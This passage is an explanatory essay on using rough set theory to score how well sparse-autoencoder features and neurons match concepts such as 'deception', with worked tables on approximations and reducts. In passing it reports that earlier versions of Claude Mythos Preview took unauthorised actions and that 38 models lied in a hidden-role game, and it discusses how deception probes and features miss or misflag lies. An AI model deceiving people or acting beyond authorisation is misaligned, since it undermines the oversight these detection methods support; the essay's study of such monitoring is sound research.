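# Using rough sets to grade how well a model's feature captures a human concept

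## What is claimed when a feature is said to represent a concept

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next word. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Many of its findings have the form "this feature represents that concept". The feature is a quantity inside the model that rises on certain texts, and researchers give it a name such as "harmful requests" or "deception". The Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced rough set theory in 1982, in a different field, to describe a category when the available information is not always enough to distinguish members from non-members. The theory sorts cases into certain members, certain non-members and an undecided remainder. Interpretability researchers have no agreed way to do this for features, whose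 names often fit only partly.

A feature fires on a text when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. A feature labelled "deception" might fire on most lies, some fiction and a little honest text. It may be an imperfect lie detector, or it may respond to something wider, such as hidden motives, which appear in both lies and fiction. The model may also compute the activation without using it.

Safety assessments already use labels of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose earlier versions had taken unauthorised actions. The strength of such a finding as evidence depends on how well the labels describe the features.

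A feature's label sometimes fits it badly. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 language models play a party game in which a player with a secret role does best by lying about it, and every model lied at least once. They then examined features in one family of models that had automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these features did not activate during most of the lies, and only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The work is preliminary, with few trials for some models, but it shows that a feature can fail to activate in many of the cases its label describes.

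Some probes have the opposite fault. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's activations. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned models, tested existing deception probes on texts that looked deceptive but were labelled "honest": sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, a persona with a medieval peasant's beliefs, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line. The probes often wrongly flagged these texts as deceptive.

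### Where features and their labels come from

The word "feature" has several meanings in the field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists three: a single neuron, a direction in activation space (in effect a weighted sum of many neurons), and one unit of a sparse autoencoder. The differences hardly matter when comparing a feature with a concept, because each produces a number for every input, and researchers interpret that number as a sign of whether the concept is present.

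The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is now the usual source. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It takes a list of activations *h*, computes from it a much longer list *z* in which only a few entries differ from zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt list. The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilding, the other term penalises activity in *z*, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of *z* is one feature. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, the hope is that each entry will answer to a single concept, whereas an ordinary neuron often responds strongly to several that seem unrelated.

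Training an SAE does not involve any concepts. An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), and none of them comes with a correct description that a proposed one could be checked against. The features are labelled afterwards, mostly by machine. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model is given a small sample of documents on which the feature is active and asked for a description of about ten to twenty tokens (words or pieces of words). Many versions rely heavily on the documents that activate the feature most strongly. A second language model may then try to predict the feature's activations from the description alone, and the label is scored by how well those predictions match.

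A label can still be wrong after this process. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature that a public database labeled as being about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description never made the feature fire, because it responded to something narrower, the programming language Dart. Another feature, labeled "third-person singular verbs", responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Scoring does not always catch such errors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier methods that broad descriptions can score well even when they are inaccurate.

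A more basic limit is that examples on which a feature fires contain no information about the texts it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out that a feature's strongest examples might all be harmful requests even though it fails to fire on many other harmful requests. They gave a language model fifteen texts that fire a given feature, had it write ten more of the same sort, and counted how many of the new texts also fired the feature. Most features did well, but of 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation was not the cause, since human judges rated 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine examples. The failing features made up only about 6% of the high-scoring ones, though the test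 excluded features that fire rarely. Nothing in the failing features' labels indicated the problem.

### A concept as a set of inputs

Measuring how well a feature agrees with a concept requires describing both in the same form. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, which is a fair account of the word but doesn't provide anything to count. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying a concept with the set of inputs to which it applies, which philosophers call its extension. The proposal sets aside the older idea that a concept exists apart from its instances, on the practical grounds that researchers already name features by looking at examples and check the names on further examples. A feature also defines a set, the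 inputs on which it fires, so its match with the concept can be measured by how much the two sets overlap.

With invented numbers, the "deception" feature might look like this over a thousand texts.

| Kind of text | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fiction | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Honest text | 10 | 690 | 700 |
| All texts | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Let the concept be the set of 100 lies. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that are on lies, which is 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of lies on which the feature fires, which is 80 of 100, or 80%. Two other scores each combine precision and recall into one number. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either is low, and it equals 2 × 80 / (120 + 100), or 0.73. IoU, short for intersection over union, is the number of lies on which the feature fires divided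 by the number of texts that are lies, make the feature fire, or both. It equals 80 / 140, or 0.57. Since F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), the two scores always rank features in the same order.

Accuracy, the share of texts on which the feature and the label agree, would be a poor substitute. It is 94% here, but a feature that never fired would get 90%.

These scores depend on the collection of texts as well as on the feature. Suppose the collection had a tenth as many lies, 10 beside the same 900 other texts, and the feature still caught 8 of them. Recall would stay at 80%, but precision would fall to 17% (8 of 48) because the 40 false alarms would remain.

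Precision and recall also depend on the labellers, who must decide whether a story in which one character deceives another belongs to the concept. Suppose 40 of the 200 pieces of fiction are such stories, and the feature fires on 30 of them and on no other fiction. If the labellers include these stories, the concept grows to 140 texts, precision rises from 67% to 92%, and recall barely changes, at 79%, even though the model is the same. Treating a concept as a set makes the comparison exact, but every result holds only for one set of labels on one collection of texts.

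*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show why precision or recall alone will not pick out the right label. An imaginary neuron fires on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Under the label "animal", the neuron has perfect precision, since everything that fires it is an animal, but a recall of only one half. Under the label "dog", recall is perfect and precision is two thirds. Only "pet" scores 1 on both, which gives it an IoU of 1. (The paper uses the names the other way round, because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's firing; its "recall" is precision as defined above.) Inspecting only the inputs that fire a feature most strongly measures precision, and only at the top of the feature's range, so a label like "harmful requests" can look flawless on a feature that misses most harmful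 requests.

### Information, use and error

Even a high F1 would not settle what "represents" means. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

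Information is the easiest to show. In the table, one text in ten is a lie, but the share is two in three among texts that fire the feature and about one in forty-four among those that don't. Knowing whether the feature fires therefore reduces uncertainty about the label. Harding quantifies this reduction with mutual information, the standard measure, and shows that a sufficiently accurate probe guarantees a certain amount of it.

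But it is easy for one thing to carry information about another. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that if carrying information is enough for representation, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The information something carries also doesn't determine a single thing that it represents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and so carry information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture, all at once. The "deception" feature likewise carries information about lies, hidden motives and plot twists.

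To say that a model uses a feature is to claim that the feature affects what the model does. A feature's activation can track lies closely and still have no effect on anything the model writes. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a feature to be both predictive of its concept and causally relevant to it. A table of when the feature fires and how each example is labeled cannot show whether the feature is causally relevant. That takes experiments that alter the feature and observe the output.

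Error is the most contested of the three. Harding describes a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One might explain the mistake by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, but that makes sense only if an internal state can be about parts of speech and still be wrong about this word. Carrying information isn't enough to make a state about something. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the scene from left to right. The wearer reaches to the wrong side, yet their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. If a feature's content is whatever it correlates with, the forty firings on fiction and honest text are part of what it detects rather than mistakes. Zhang and colleagues accept something close to this, since they count the set of inputs that fire a unit as a concept, whether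 or not people have a word for it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps the requirement that a representation be used, but drops the condition that it must be able to misrepresent. The paper's argument is that representation is meant to explain success and misrepresentation is meant to explain failure, so neither explains anything by itself, and a test for whether something is a representation need not include the possibility of error.

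For someone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, the dispute matters less than it seems. The user has already decided that the alarm should detect lies, so a firing on a novel is an error by that standard, whatever the feature represents in the model. Precision and recall measure error in this sense. It is easily mistaken for an error by the model, because the same label is used for both. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) urges researchers to distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here the activation, from its content, which is what the activation stands for. The table describes only how the activation behaves, whereas a label such as "deception" names a proposed content.

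### Sorting cases by what the information can settle

Rough sets belong with the claim about information. Suppose a table lists whether each of nine patients has a fever and whether each has a cough, and a laboratory test later shows who had influenza. All three patients with both symptoms had it, and neither of the two with no symptoms did. Of the four with a fever and no cough, three had influenza and one did not. The table records the same symptoms for all four, so no rule based on it can separate the one from the three. Rough set theory counts the first three patients as definite members of the category, the two without symptoms as definite non-members, and the four as its boundary. Each of the four either had influenza or did not, but the table is too coarse to show which, and a further symptom might split the group. *Foundations of Rough Set Theory* (Banerjee, Chakraborty and colleagues,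 2025) traces this emphasis on coarse information to Pawlak, who came to contrast the graininess of knowledge, which rough sets describe, with the matters of degree that fuzzy sets describe.

The same sorting applies to a language model, with texts in place of patients, features in place of symptoms and "is a lie" in place of the diagnosis. No published study appears to have done this. Searches that paired rough sets with sparse autoencoders, neurons or language model interpretability found no application.

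The closest work is by Zhang and colleagues, who group inputs by the exact pattern of units that fire on them. In Pawlak's theory, inputs with the same pattern are indistinguishable. Zhang and colleagues then use formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies how groups of objects and their shared attributes nest, and score the fit between units and concepts with F1. They also note that a group defined by the state of every unit at once can be very small, which would be a problem for any rough-set treatment too. With tens of thousands of features, many texts could end up alone in their groups, and a group of one always falls wholly inside or wholly outside the concept, even if the features have nothing to do with lying.

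## What the lower and upper approximations say about a feature

Pawlak's theory starts with a table that has one row for each case and one column for each thing recorded about it. Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rudiments of rough sets*, write *U* for the set of all cases and treat each column as a function *a* that gives every case *x* a value *a*(*x*). If the cases are texts and the columns are features, the values can be "fires" and "silent", or several levels of activation.

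Choose a set *B* of columns. Two cases *x* and *y* are indiscernible by *B* if *a*(*x*) = *a*(*y*) for every column *a* in *B*. This relation divides *U* into blocks, and each case falls into exactly one of them. Write *B*(*x*) for the block that contains *x*, and let *X* be a concept, meaning some subset of *U*. The concept has two approximations:

lower(*X*) = { *x* in *U* : *B*(*x*) ⊆ *X* }

upper(*X*) = { *x* in *U* : *B*(*x*) ∩ *X* ≠ ∅ }

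The lower approximation is the set of cases whose whole block lies inside the concept. The upper approximation is the set of cases whose block contains at least one member of the concept. The boundary region is the upper approximation minus the lower one. Yao, Wong and Lin (1997), in *A Review of Rough Set Models*, describe the pair as the closest fit the blocks allow. The lower approximation is the largest union of blocks inside the concept, and the upper is the smallest union of blocks that contains the concept. The concept is crisp with respect to *B* if the two approximations are equal, and rough otherwise.

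Pawlak and Skowron offer this as a model of vague concepts such as "beautiful painting". With labelled texts, as with the influenza patients, the boundary exists only because the available information is too coarse. Banerjee and colleagues note that a change of context can move a borderline case into or out of the concept. Adding a feature to the table is one such change.

Two ratios summarise the result. Vertical bars stand for the number of cases in a set.

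approximation accuracy = |lower(*X*)| / |upper(*X*)|

dependency degree = (|lower(*X*)| + |lower(not *X*)|) / |*U*|

The dependency degree is the share of all cases that the columns place definitely inside or outside the concept, so it equals 1 minus the boundary's share of *U*. Pawlak and Skowron define it for any number of categories; this is the version for two. Both ratios describe a whole concept. The rough membership of a single case *x* is the share of its block that belongs to the concept, |*B*(*x*) ∩ *X*| / |*B*(*x*)|.

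Pawlak, in *Vagueness*, works through a table of six patients.

| Patient | Headache | Muscle pain | Temperature | Flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | high | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | high | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | very high | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | normal | no |
| 5 | yes | no | high | no |
| 6 | no | yes | very high | yes |

Patients 2 and 5 have identical symptoms, but only patient 2 has flu. The lower approximation of "flu" is therefore patients 1, 3 and 6, the upper approximation adds patients 2 and 5, and the accuracy is 3/5. For "not flu", the lower approximation is patient 4 alone and the upper approximation is patients 2, 4 and 5, so the accuracy is 1/3. A concept and its opposite always have the same boundary, but their accuracies can differ. The dependency degree is 4/6 for both.

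### One feature that is on or off

Most claims about features concern one feature and one threshold. The rough-set figures from here on are new calculations that use invented numbers unless a source is named.

A single on/off feature sorts texts into only two blocks, those where it fires and those where it is silent. The rough membership of a firing text is the feature's precision. For a silent text, it is the false omission rate, the share of silent texts that have the concept. These two values determine which approximations each block belongs to.

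A feature usually makes both kinds of error. Some texts in the firing block lack the concept, as do most texts in the silent block, so neither block belongs to the lower approximation, and it is empty. Each block also contains at least one text with the concept, so the upper approximation includes both blocks and covers the whole collection. Accuracy is 0 / |*U*| = 0, and the dependency degree is also 0.

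The invented "deception" feature has a precision of 67% and misses 20 lies, which are among the 880 texts where it doesn't fire. Its F1 is 0.73 and its approximation accuracy is 0. A feature that fired on 99 of 100 lies and on only one of 900 other texts would have an F1 of 0.99, but its approximation accuracy would still be 0, the same as for a feature that fires at random. One false alarm and one miss are enough to reduce the accuracy to 0. Nearly every real feature makes both kinds of error, so this strict measure is close to useless for grading single on/off features.

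The rough-set approach is more useful when the errors are all of one kind. Pawlak divides rough concepts into four classes according to whether the lower approximation is empty and whether the upper approximation includes every object.

| Pawlak's class | Lower approximation | Upper approximation | One on/off feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly definable | not empty | not everything | impossible |
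| Internally indefinable | empty | not everything | false alarms but no misses |
| Externally indefinable | not empty | everything | misses but no false alarms |
| Totally indefinable | empty | everything | both false alarms and misses |

A roughly definable concept needs at least three blocks: one inside the concept, one outside it and one mixed. A single on/off feature divides texts into only two blocks, so it can't identify some texts as inside the concept, rule out others and leave the rest undecided, which is what one would most want from a detector.

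A concept is internally indefinable if the feature always fires when the concept is present but sometimes fires when it is absent. A text where the feature doesn't fire can be ruled out, but a text where it fires may or may not contain the concept. Suppose a feature fires on 100 texts out of 1,000, including all 63 that contain a harmful request. Its approximation accuracy is 0, because no block lies inside the concept, but its dependency degree is 0.9, because it rules out the other 900 texts. The dependency degree is more useful for screening text, because approximation accuracy doesn't reflect how many texts are ruled out unless the features also confirm the concept in some texts.

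In the opposite case, a feature fires only on texts that contain the concept but misses some of them. A text on which it fires therefore contains the concept, while one on which it does not fire may or may not. The concept is externally indefinable, and accuracy equals the share of texts in the collection on which the feature fires. The insensitive features that Tian and colleagues found, which had clean top examples but many misses, would fit this case if they never fired on texts without the concept.

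(The definitions take no notice of which value counts as "on". A feature that is silent on every lie and fires on everything else makes the concept crisp, with an accuracy of 1.)

The imaginary neuron of Oikarinen and colleagues shows how the classes affect the choice of a label. It fires on two dogs and a cat and is silent on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" is crisp. "Dog" is internally indefinable, with an accuracy of 0, because the cat shares a block with the dogs. "Animal" gets an accuracy of 1, even though the neuron fires on only half of the animals, because all six images show animals and both blocks therefore lie wholly inside the concept. If we add a seventh image, of a car that leaves the neuron silent, "animal" becomes externally indefinable and its accuracy falls to 3/7. It still ranks above "dog", whereas IoU ranks "dog" first, at 0.67 against 0.5. The rankings differ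 because IoU depends on how many images the neuron and the label disagree on, while approximation accuracy is above 0 only if every image in at least one of the two blocks fits the label.

"Cat" also has an accuracy of 0 for this neuron, but "dog or cat" has an accuracy of 1. Pawlak and Skowron list the general rule that the lower approximation of a union contains the lower approximations of its parts and can be larger than their union. So a score of 0 for the label "lies" doesn't show that a feature lacks a clear meaning, because the feature may fit "lies or fiction" perfectly.

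### Splitting the firings by strength

A feature's activation is a number, and reducing it to on or off discards most of its information. Suppose a researcher instead sorts 1,000 texts into four levels of activation.

| Activation level | Texts | With the concept | Rough membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 900 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Low | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 30 | 24 | 0.80 |
| High | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
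| All | 1,000 | 63 | |

If we treat the feature as on or off, it fires on 100 texts, 54 of which have the concept. Its precision is 0.54, its recall is 54/63, or 0.86, and its F1 is 2 × 54 / (100 + 63), or 0.66. The on/off accuracy is still 0.

The four activation levels give four blocks. Only the high block lies wholly inside the concept, so its 20 texts form the lower approximation. Every block contains some text with the concept, so the upper approximation is still the whole collection. Accuracy is 20/1,000, or 0.02, and the concept has moved from totally to externally indefinable. Although this accuracy is low, a value above zero shows that there is an activation level at which every text has the concept, which the F1 of 0.66 does not show.

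The rough memberships show that 40 of the feature's 46 false alarms are at the low level, six are at the medium level and none are at the high level. A user who ignored the low level would have a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.78, which is higher than before. A user who trusted only the high level would have perfect precision, but a recall of 0.32 and an F1 of 0.48.

Now compare a second feature that also fires on 100 texts and catches 54 of the 63, but has its hits spread evenly: 27 of 50 at the low level, 16 of 30 at the medium level and 11 of 20 at the high level. Its precision, recall and F1 are identical to those of the first feature. Yet a strong firing means no more than a weak one, and its approximation accuracy is 0 with four levels just as it was with two. F1 at a single threshold can't separate these two features, although most people would want to rely on them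 quite differently. (A curve of precision against recall at every threshold would separate them as well, so this is an argument for keeping the levels, and only partly one for rough sets.)

The table also shows how much the strict measures depend on a few texts. Nine of the 900 silent texts have the concept. If the labellers decided on review that those nine never had it, the whole silent block would leave the upper approximation, which would shrink from 1,000 texts to 100. Accuracy would rise tenfold to 0.2 and the dependency degree would rise from 0.02 to 0.92, but F1 would only rise from 0.66 to 0.70. Changing one label in the high block would instead empty the lower approximation and reduce the original accuracy to 0. Labels on text are seldom reliable to one in a hundred, so a strict score will often reflect the labelling more than the feature. Tolerant approximations address this by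 allowing a stated share of exceptions in each block. The high block's 20 out of 20 is also a small sample, so any claim about texts outside the collection needs a statistical test.

### Where the levels should lie

Pawlak's definitions don't fix the cut-offs between levels, but recent work on neurons gives some reason to set them near the extremes of a feature's activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that its neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass through the model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They could also describe stronger firings more precisely. Using their written descriptions, a second model could tell passages that fire a neuron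 from random text with 95% accuracy. That is good classification, but if the remaining errors include both false positives and false negatives, the on/off approximation accuracy is 0, and only a separate level for strong firings could raise it.

The useful cut-off seems to vary between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of its neurons a model must keep for each token so that its error rises by no more than the same 2.9%. This share differed widely across 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had kept. A percentile that marks the start of "strong" in one model therefore can't be assumed to do so in another. These measurements also cover only influence on the model's predictions, not how activations relate to labels. An activation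 too weak to matter for the predictions may still carry information about whether a text is a lie.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, gives examples of what neurons respond to weakly. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In a table of activation levels, texts about other voyages and steam engines would fill the Titanic neuron's low block and keep it mixed for the label "Titanic", while the high block could be pure. For the wider label "sea travel and steam technology", the low block might be pure as well. Cammarata opposes imposing one standard cut-off on all neurons and would rather trust the ranges that each neuron has learned. That may be right for understanding a neuron, but it lets a researcher choose the levels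 after seeing the labels, and with enough freedom almost any feature can be given a pure top block. A rough-set score means little unless the cut-offs are fixed before the labels are seen, or chosen on one set of texts and tested on another.

### Negative activations as a level of their own

In a standard sparse autoencoder, a feature's activation is zero or positive, so "silent" is a natural bottom level. In most current models, however, a neuron's activation can be negative, sometimes strongly so. A rule that counts a neuron as firing when its activation exceeds a positive threshold puts every negative value into the silent block.

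Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running total that later layers read. The sign matters because a negative activation adds a vector pointing the opposite way from a positive one. The two signs can serve different functions, and people who study neurons now often describe them separately, as the two "poles" of a neuron.

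*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the companion article from Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the word "John", both when a text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this only through its negative activations, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention John. In a table with the levels silent, low, medium and high, every text on which the neuron is known to promote "John" would be in the silent block, together with all the texts on which it has no effect.

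*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) gives further evidence that negative values matter. It reports that, for a small group of neurons, clamping only the negative pre-activations (the values before the activation function is applied) damaged the model's grammar far more than comparable changes elsewhere. A pre-activation is not quite the same quantity as the final activation, but the result makes it hard to defend treating every value below zero as inactive.

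The remedy is to divide the feature's activations into one more level. In the table of 1,000 texts, suppose that 40 of the 900 silent texts in fact had strongly negative activations, and that these 40 included all nine of the missed texts with the concept. Splitting them off leaves 860 silent texts, none with the concept. The upper approximation falls to 140 texts, accuracy rises from 0.02 to 20/140, or 0.14, and the dependency degree rises from 0.02 to 0.88. The concept is now roughly definable, because 20 texts certainly have it, 860 certainly don't, and only 120 are undecided. The model and the labels are unchanged, and only the grouping of activations differs. The split would have helped little if the missed texts had been scattered among the near-zero activations, so it is also a quick way to check whether the feature really missed those texts or responded to them with negative activations.

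Separating the poles also matters for recent claims that neurons are easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how much one counts weak activations and on what one accepts as "one thing". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

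Both results are encouraging for anyone hoping to find pure blocks, but neither is a rough-set score. "One main job" allows for offshoots, and a single offshoot text is enough to make a block mixed. Shone and Dunlap's figure concerns what a neuron adds on one text at a time, whereas a block gathers many texts, and the "John" neuron shows how much the two can differ. It has one concept if judged by what it adds, but two if judged by the texts that drive it. For the label "the Gospels", its strongly negative block would be mixed because it also contains texts about password-crackers. The label "texts where the next word is John" would probably fit much better. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure, which until such a study appears is best taken as one experienced researcher's estimate.

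### Approximation accuracy as a floor on IoU

Interpretability researchers already use overlap scores such as intersection over union (IoU), and Yao and colleagues show that approximation accuracy is the IoU of the lower and upper approximations. The lower approximation lies inside the upper one, so their intersection is the lower approximation and their union is the upper one. Their IoU is therefore the size of the lower approximation divided by the size of the upper one, which is how approximation accuracy is defined.

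One can go a step further and bound the IoU of actual detectors. Let *D* be the set of texts on which some detector fires. Suppose the detector fires on everything in the lower approximation and on nothing outside the upper one, as any sensible detector built from the same features would. Then

lower(*X*) ⊆ *D* ⊆ upper(*X*).

The concept *X* satisfies the same two inclusions by definition. So every text in the lower approximation belongs to both *D* and *X*, and no text outside the upper approximation belongs to either. The intersection of *D* and *X* is at least as large as the lower approximation, and their union is at most as large as the upper one. Hence

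IoU(*D*, *X*) = |*D* ∩ *X*| / |*D* ∪ *X*| ≥ |lower(*X*)| / |upper(*X*)|,

and the right-hand side is the approximation accuracy. By the formula that links F1 to IoU, an accuracy of α also guarantees an F1 of at least 2α / (1 + α).

This floor is the highest that holds for all such detectors. A detector that fired on the lower approximation and on exactly those boundary texts that lack the concept would have an IoU equal to the accuracy. Building it would require the labels inside each block, which the features don't supply. Detectors that treat all texts in a block alike usually do better. In the first four-level table, the floor is 0.02, and eight detectors fire on the whole high block and any combination of the other three blocks, including none. The worst, which fires on high and silent texts, has an IoU of 0.03, and the best, which fires on high and medium texts, has an IoU of 0.64.

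A high approximation accuracy is therefore a strong result. If it is 0.9, every detector that respects the two approximations has an IoU of at least 0.9 and an F1 of at least 0.947, however it handles the boundary. But we can infer almost nothing from a low accuracy about how good the best detector is. For example, the feature that caught 99 of 100 lies with one false alarm has an accuracy of 0 and an IoU of 0.98.

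### More features, smaller blocks

So far the table has had one column. Adding a second feature can split blocks but never merge them, because texts that differ on the first feature still differ when another is added. Splitting a block that lies wholly inside the concept leaves every piece inside it, so the lower approximation can't lose a text. A block with no texts in the concept splits into pieces that have none either, so the upper approximation can't gain a text. Accuracy is the size of the lower approximation divided by the size of the upper, so it can't fall. By the same argument, the dependency degree can't fall either. Both results also hold when one feature's activation is cut into finer levels.

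Two features that each have an accuracy of 0 can have a higher accuracy together, as Pawlak's table of six patients shows. (He gives the result for all three symptoms; the others are calculated from his table.) Headache alone has an accuracy of 0 for flu, because two of the three patients with a headache have flu, and so do two of the three without one. Muscle pain alone also has an accuracy of 0. Together, the two symptoms isolate patient 3, the only one with both, and accuracy rises to 1/6. Adding temperature raises it to 3/5. This is an advantage over scoring features one at a time, because a concept such as deception may well depend on a combination, for example a feature for a false statement and one for a speaker who knows it is false.

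But the hospital could also add a column with each patient's admission number. Patients 2 and 5 would then differ, every patient would have their own block, and accuracy would be 1, but this wouldn't show that admission numbers explain flu. When each block contains only one case, the lower and upper approximations both equal the concept exactly for any labelling, even one assigned by coin toss.

A small number of a language model's features can give every text its own pattern. Ten on/off features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, more than the number of texts in a collection of 1,000. If 20 features each fire on a random half of those texts, independently of one another and of the concept, there are about a million possible patterns, and the expected number of pairs of texts that share one is 0.48. These meaningless features would then score an accuracy of 1, or very nearly, on any concept. Features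 of a sparse autoencoder fire on far fewer than half the texts, so it takes more of them to isolate each text, but a single autoencoder has tens of thousands. One feature is enough if a researcher records its activation to many decimal places and treats every distinct value as a separate level.

The resulting table would be of no use on new text, because a text whose pattern never occurred in the collection belongs to no known block and can't be classified. An approximation accuracy should therefore be reported with the number of features, the number of levels and the sizes of the blocks. An accuracy of 0.3 from three features and blocks of fifty texts is better evidence than an accuracy of 1 from a thousand features and blocks of one text. Pawlak and Skowron recommend balancing the accuracy of a set of rules on known cases against the length of the rules, on the principle that a shorter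 description is more likely to hold for new cases.

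## Reducts and the smallest set of features that decides a concept

A shorter list of features is better evidence only if it settles as many inputs as the full list. Pawlak and Skowron define such a list, called a reduct, through the dependency degree γ, which is the share of inputs that the features settle. If *C* is the full set of features, a subset *R* is a reduct relative to the concept when γ(*R*) = γ(*C*) and dropping any feature from *R* would lower γ. A reduct isn't always the smallest one, because another reduct may reach the same γ with fewer features. The core is the set of features that belong to every reduct.

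*Rough Sets*, by Komorowski, Pawlak and colleagues, gives an example with eight job applicants. The table lists each applicant's diploma, experience, knowledge of French and references, and whether the firm accepted them. The four columns together determine every decision. Experience and diploma are also enough, as are experience and references, and both columns in each pair are needed. Experience is the core because it is the only column in both pairs. Two applicants both have an MSc, speak French and have neutral references, but the firm accepted the one with high experience and rejected the one with medium experience. Without the experience column, they would share a mixed block.

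One can find the core without listing the reducts, because a feature belongs to it exactly when dropping that feature from *C* lowers γ. If dropping it changes nothing, the remaining features contain a reduct that does without it. If dropping it does lower γ, no set that lacks it can match *C*, since adding features never lowers the dependency degree. Komorowski and colleagues turn this test into a graded score:

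significance(*a*) = 1 − γ(*C* without *a*) / γ(*C*)

The score is 0 for every feature outside the core, and 1 for a feature without which the others settle nothing.

### The discernibility matrix

Andrzej Skowron and Cecylia Rauszer introduced a method in 1992 that finds all the reducts. For every pair of inputs with one inside the concept and one outside it, the method lists the features whose values differ between the two. These lists are the entries of the discernibility matrix. If *C* settles every input, no entry is empty, and a smaller set of features from *C* also settles every input exactly when it contains at least one feature from each entry. The reducts are the sets that meet this condition but would fail it if any feature were removed. If an entry has only one feature, that feature is in the core, and *Attribute reduction algorithm of rough sets based on spatial optimization*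 (2024) notes that researchers often use the matrix to find the core.

Here is an invented table of eight inputs and four on/off features, in which a dash means that the feature is silent.

| Input | In the concept | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Features that differ from inputs 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | fires | – | fires | – | *a*, *c* |
| 2 | yes | fires | – | fires | – | *a*, *c* |
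| 3 | yes | fires | – | – | fires | *a*, *d* |
| 4 | yes | – | fires | – | fires | *b*, *d* |
| 5 to 8 | no | – | – | – | – | |

The last column contains the entries of the matrix. A set of features that decides the concept must satisfy

(*a* or *c*) and (*a* or *d*) and (*b* or *d*).

Keeping *a* satisfies the first two brackets, and the only other way to satisfy both is to keep *c* and *d*. Combining these options with the last bracket gives

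(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *d*) or (*b* and *c* and *d*) or (*c* and *d*).

The feature *b* is unnecessary in the set {*b*, *c*, *d*}, because *c* and *d* are enough. The reducts are therefore {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *d*} and {*c*, *d*}. No feature belongs to all three, so the core is empty.

The usual scores rank *a* first, with an F1 of 0.86, against 0.67 for *c* and *d* and 0.40 for *b*. But *a* misses input 4, so it doesn't decide the concept alone, and *c* and *d* together decide it without *a*. Calling *a* "the feature for the concept" would wrongly suggest that it is sufficient or necessary, and no feature here is either. The table supports only the weaker claim that *a* belongs to two of the three reducts, which is also true of *d*, despite its lower F1.

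The reducts also divide the concept differently. If inputs 1 to 4 were lies, *a* and *b* might separate three lies told for gain from one told out of kindness, and *c* and *d* might separate two lies about the past from two about the future. Both descriptions would be correct and complete, and the label "lie" would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Finding a small reduct

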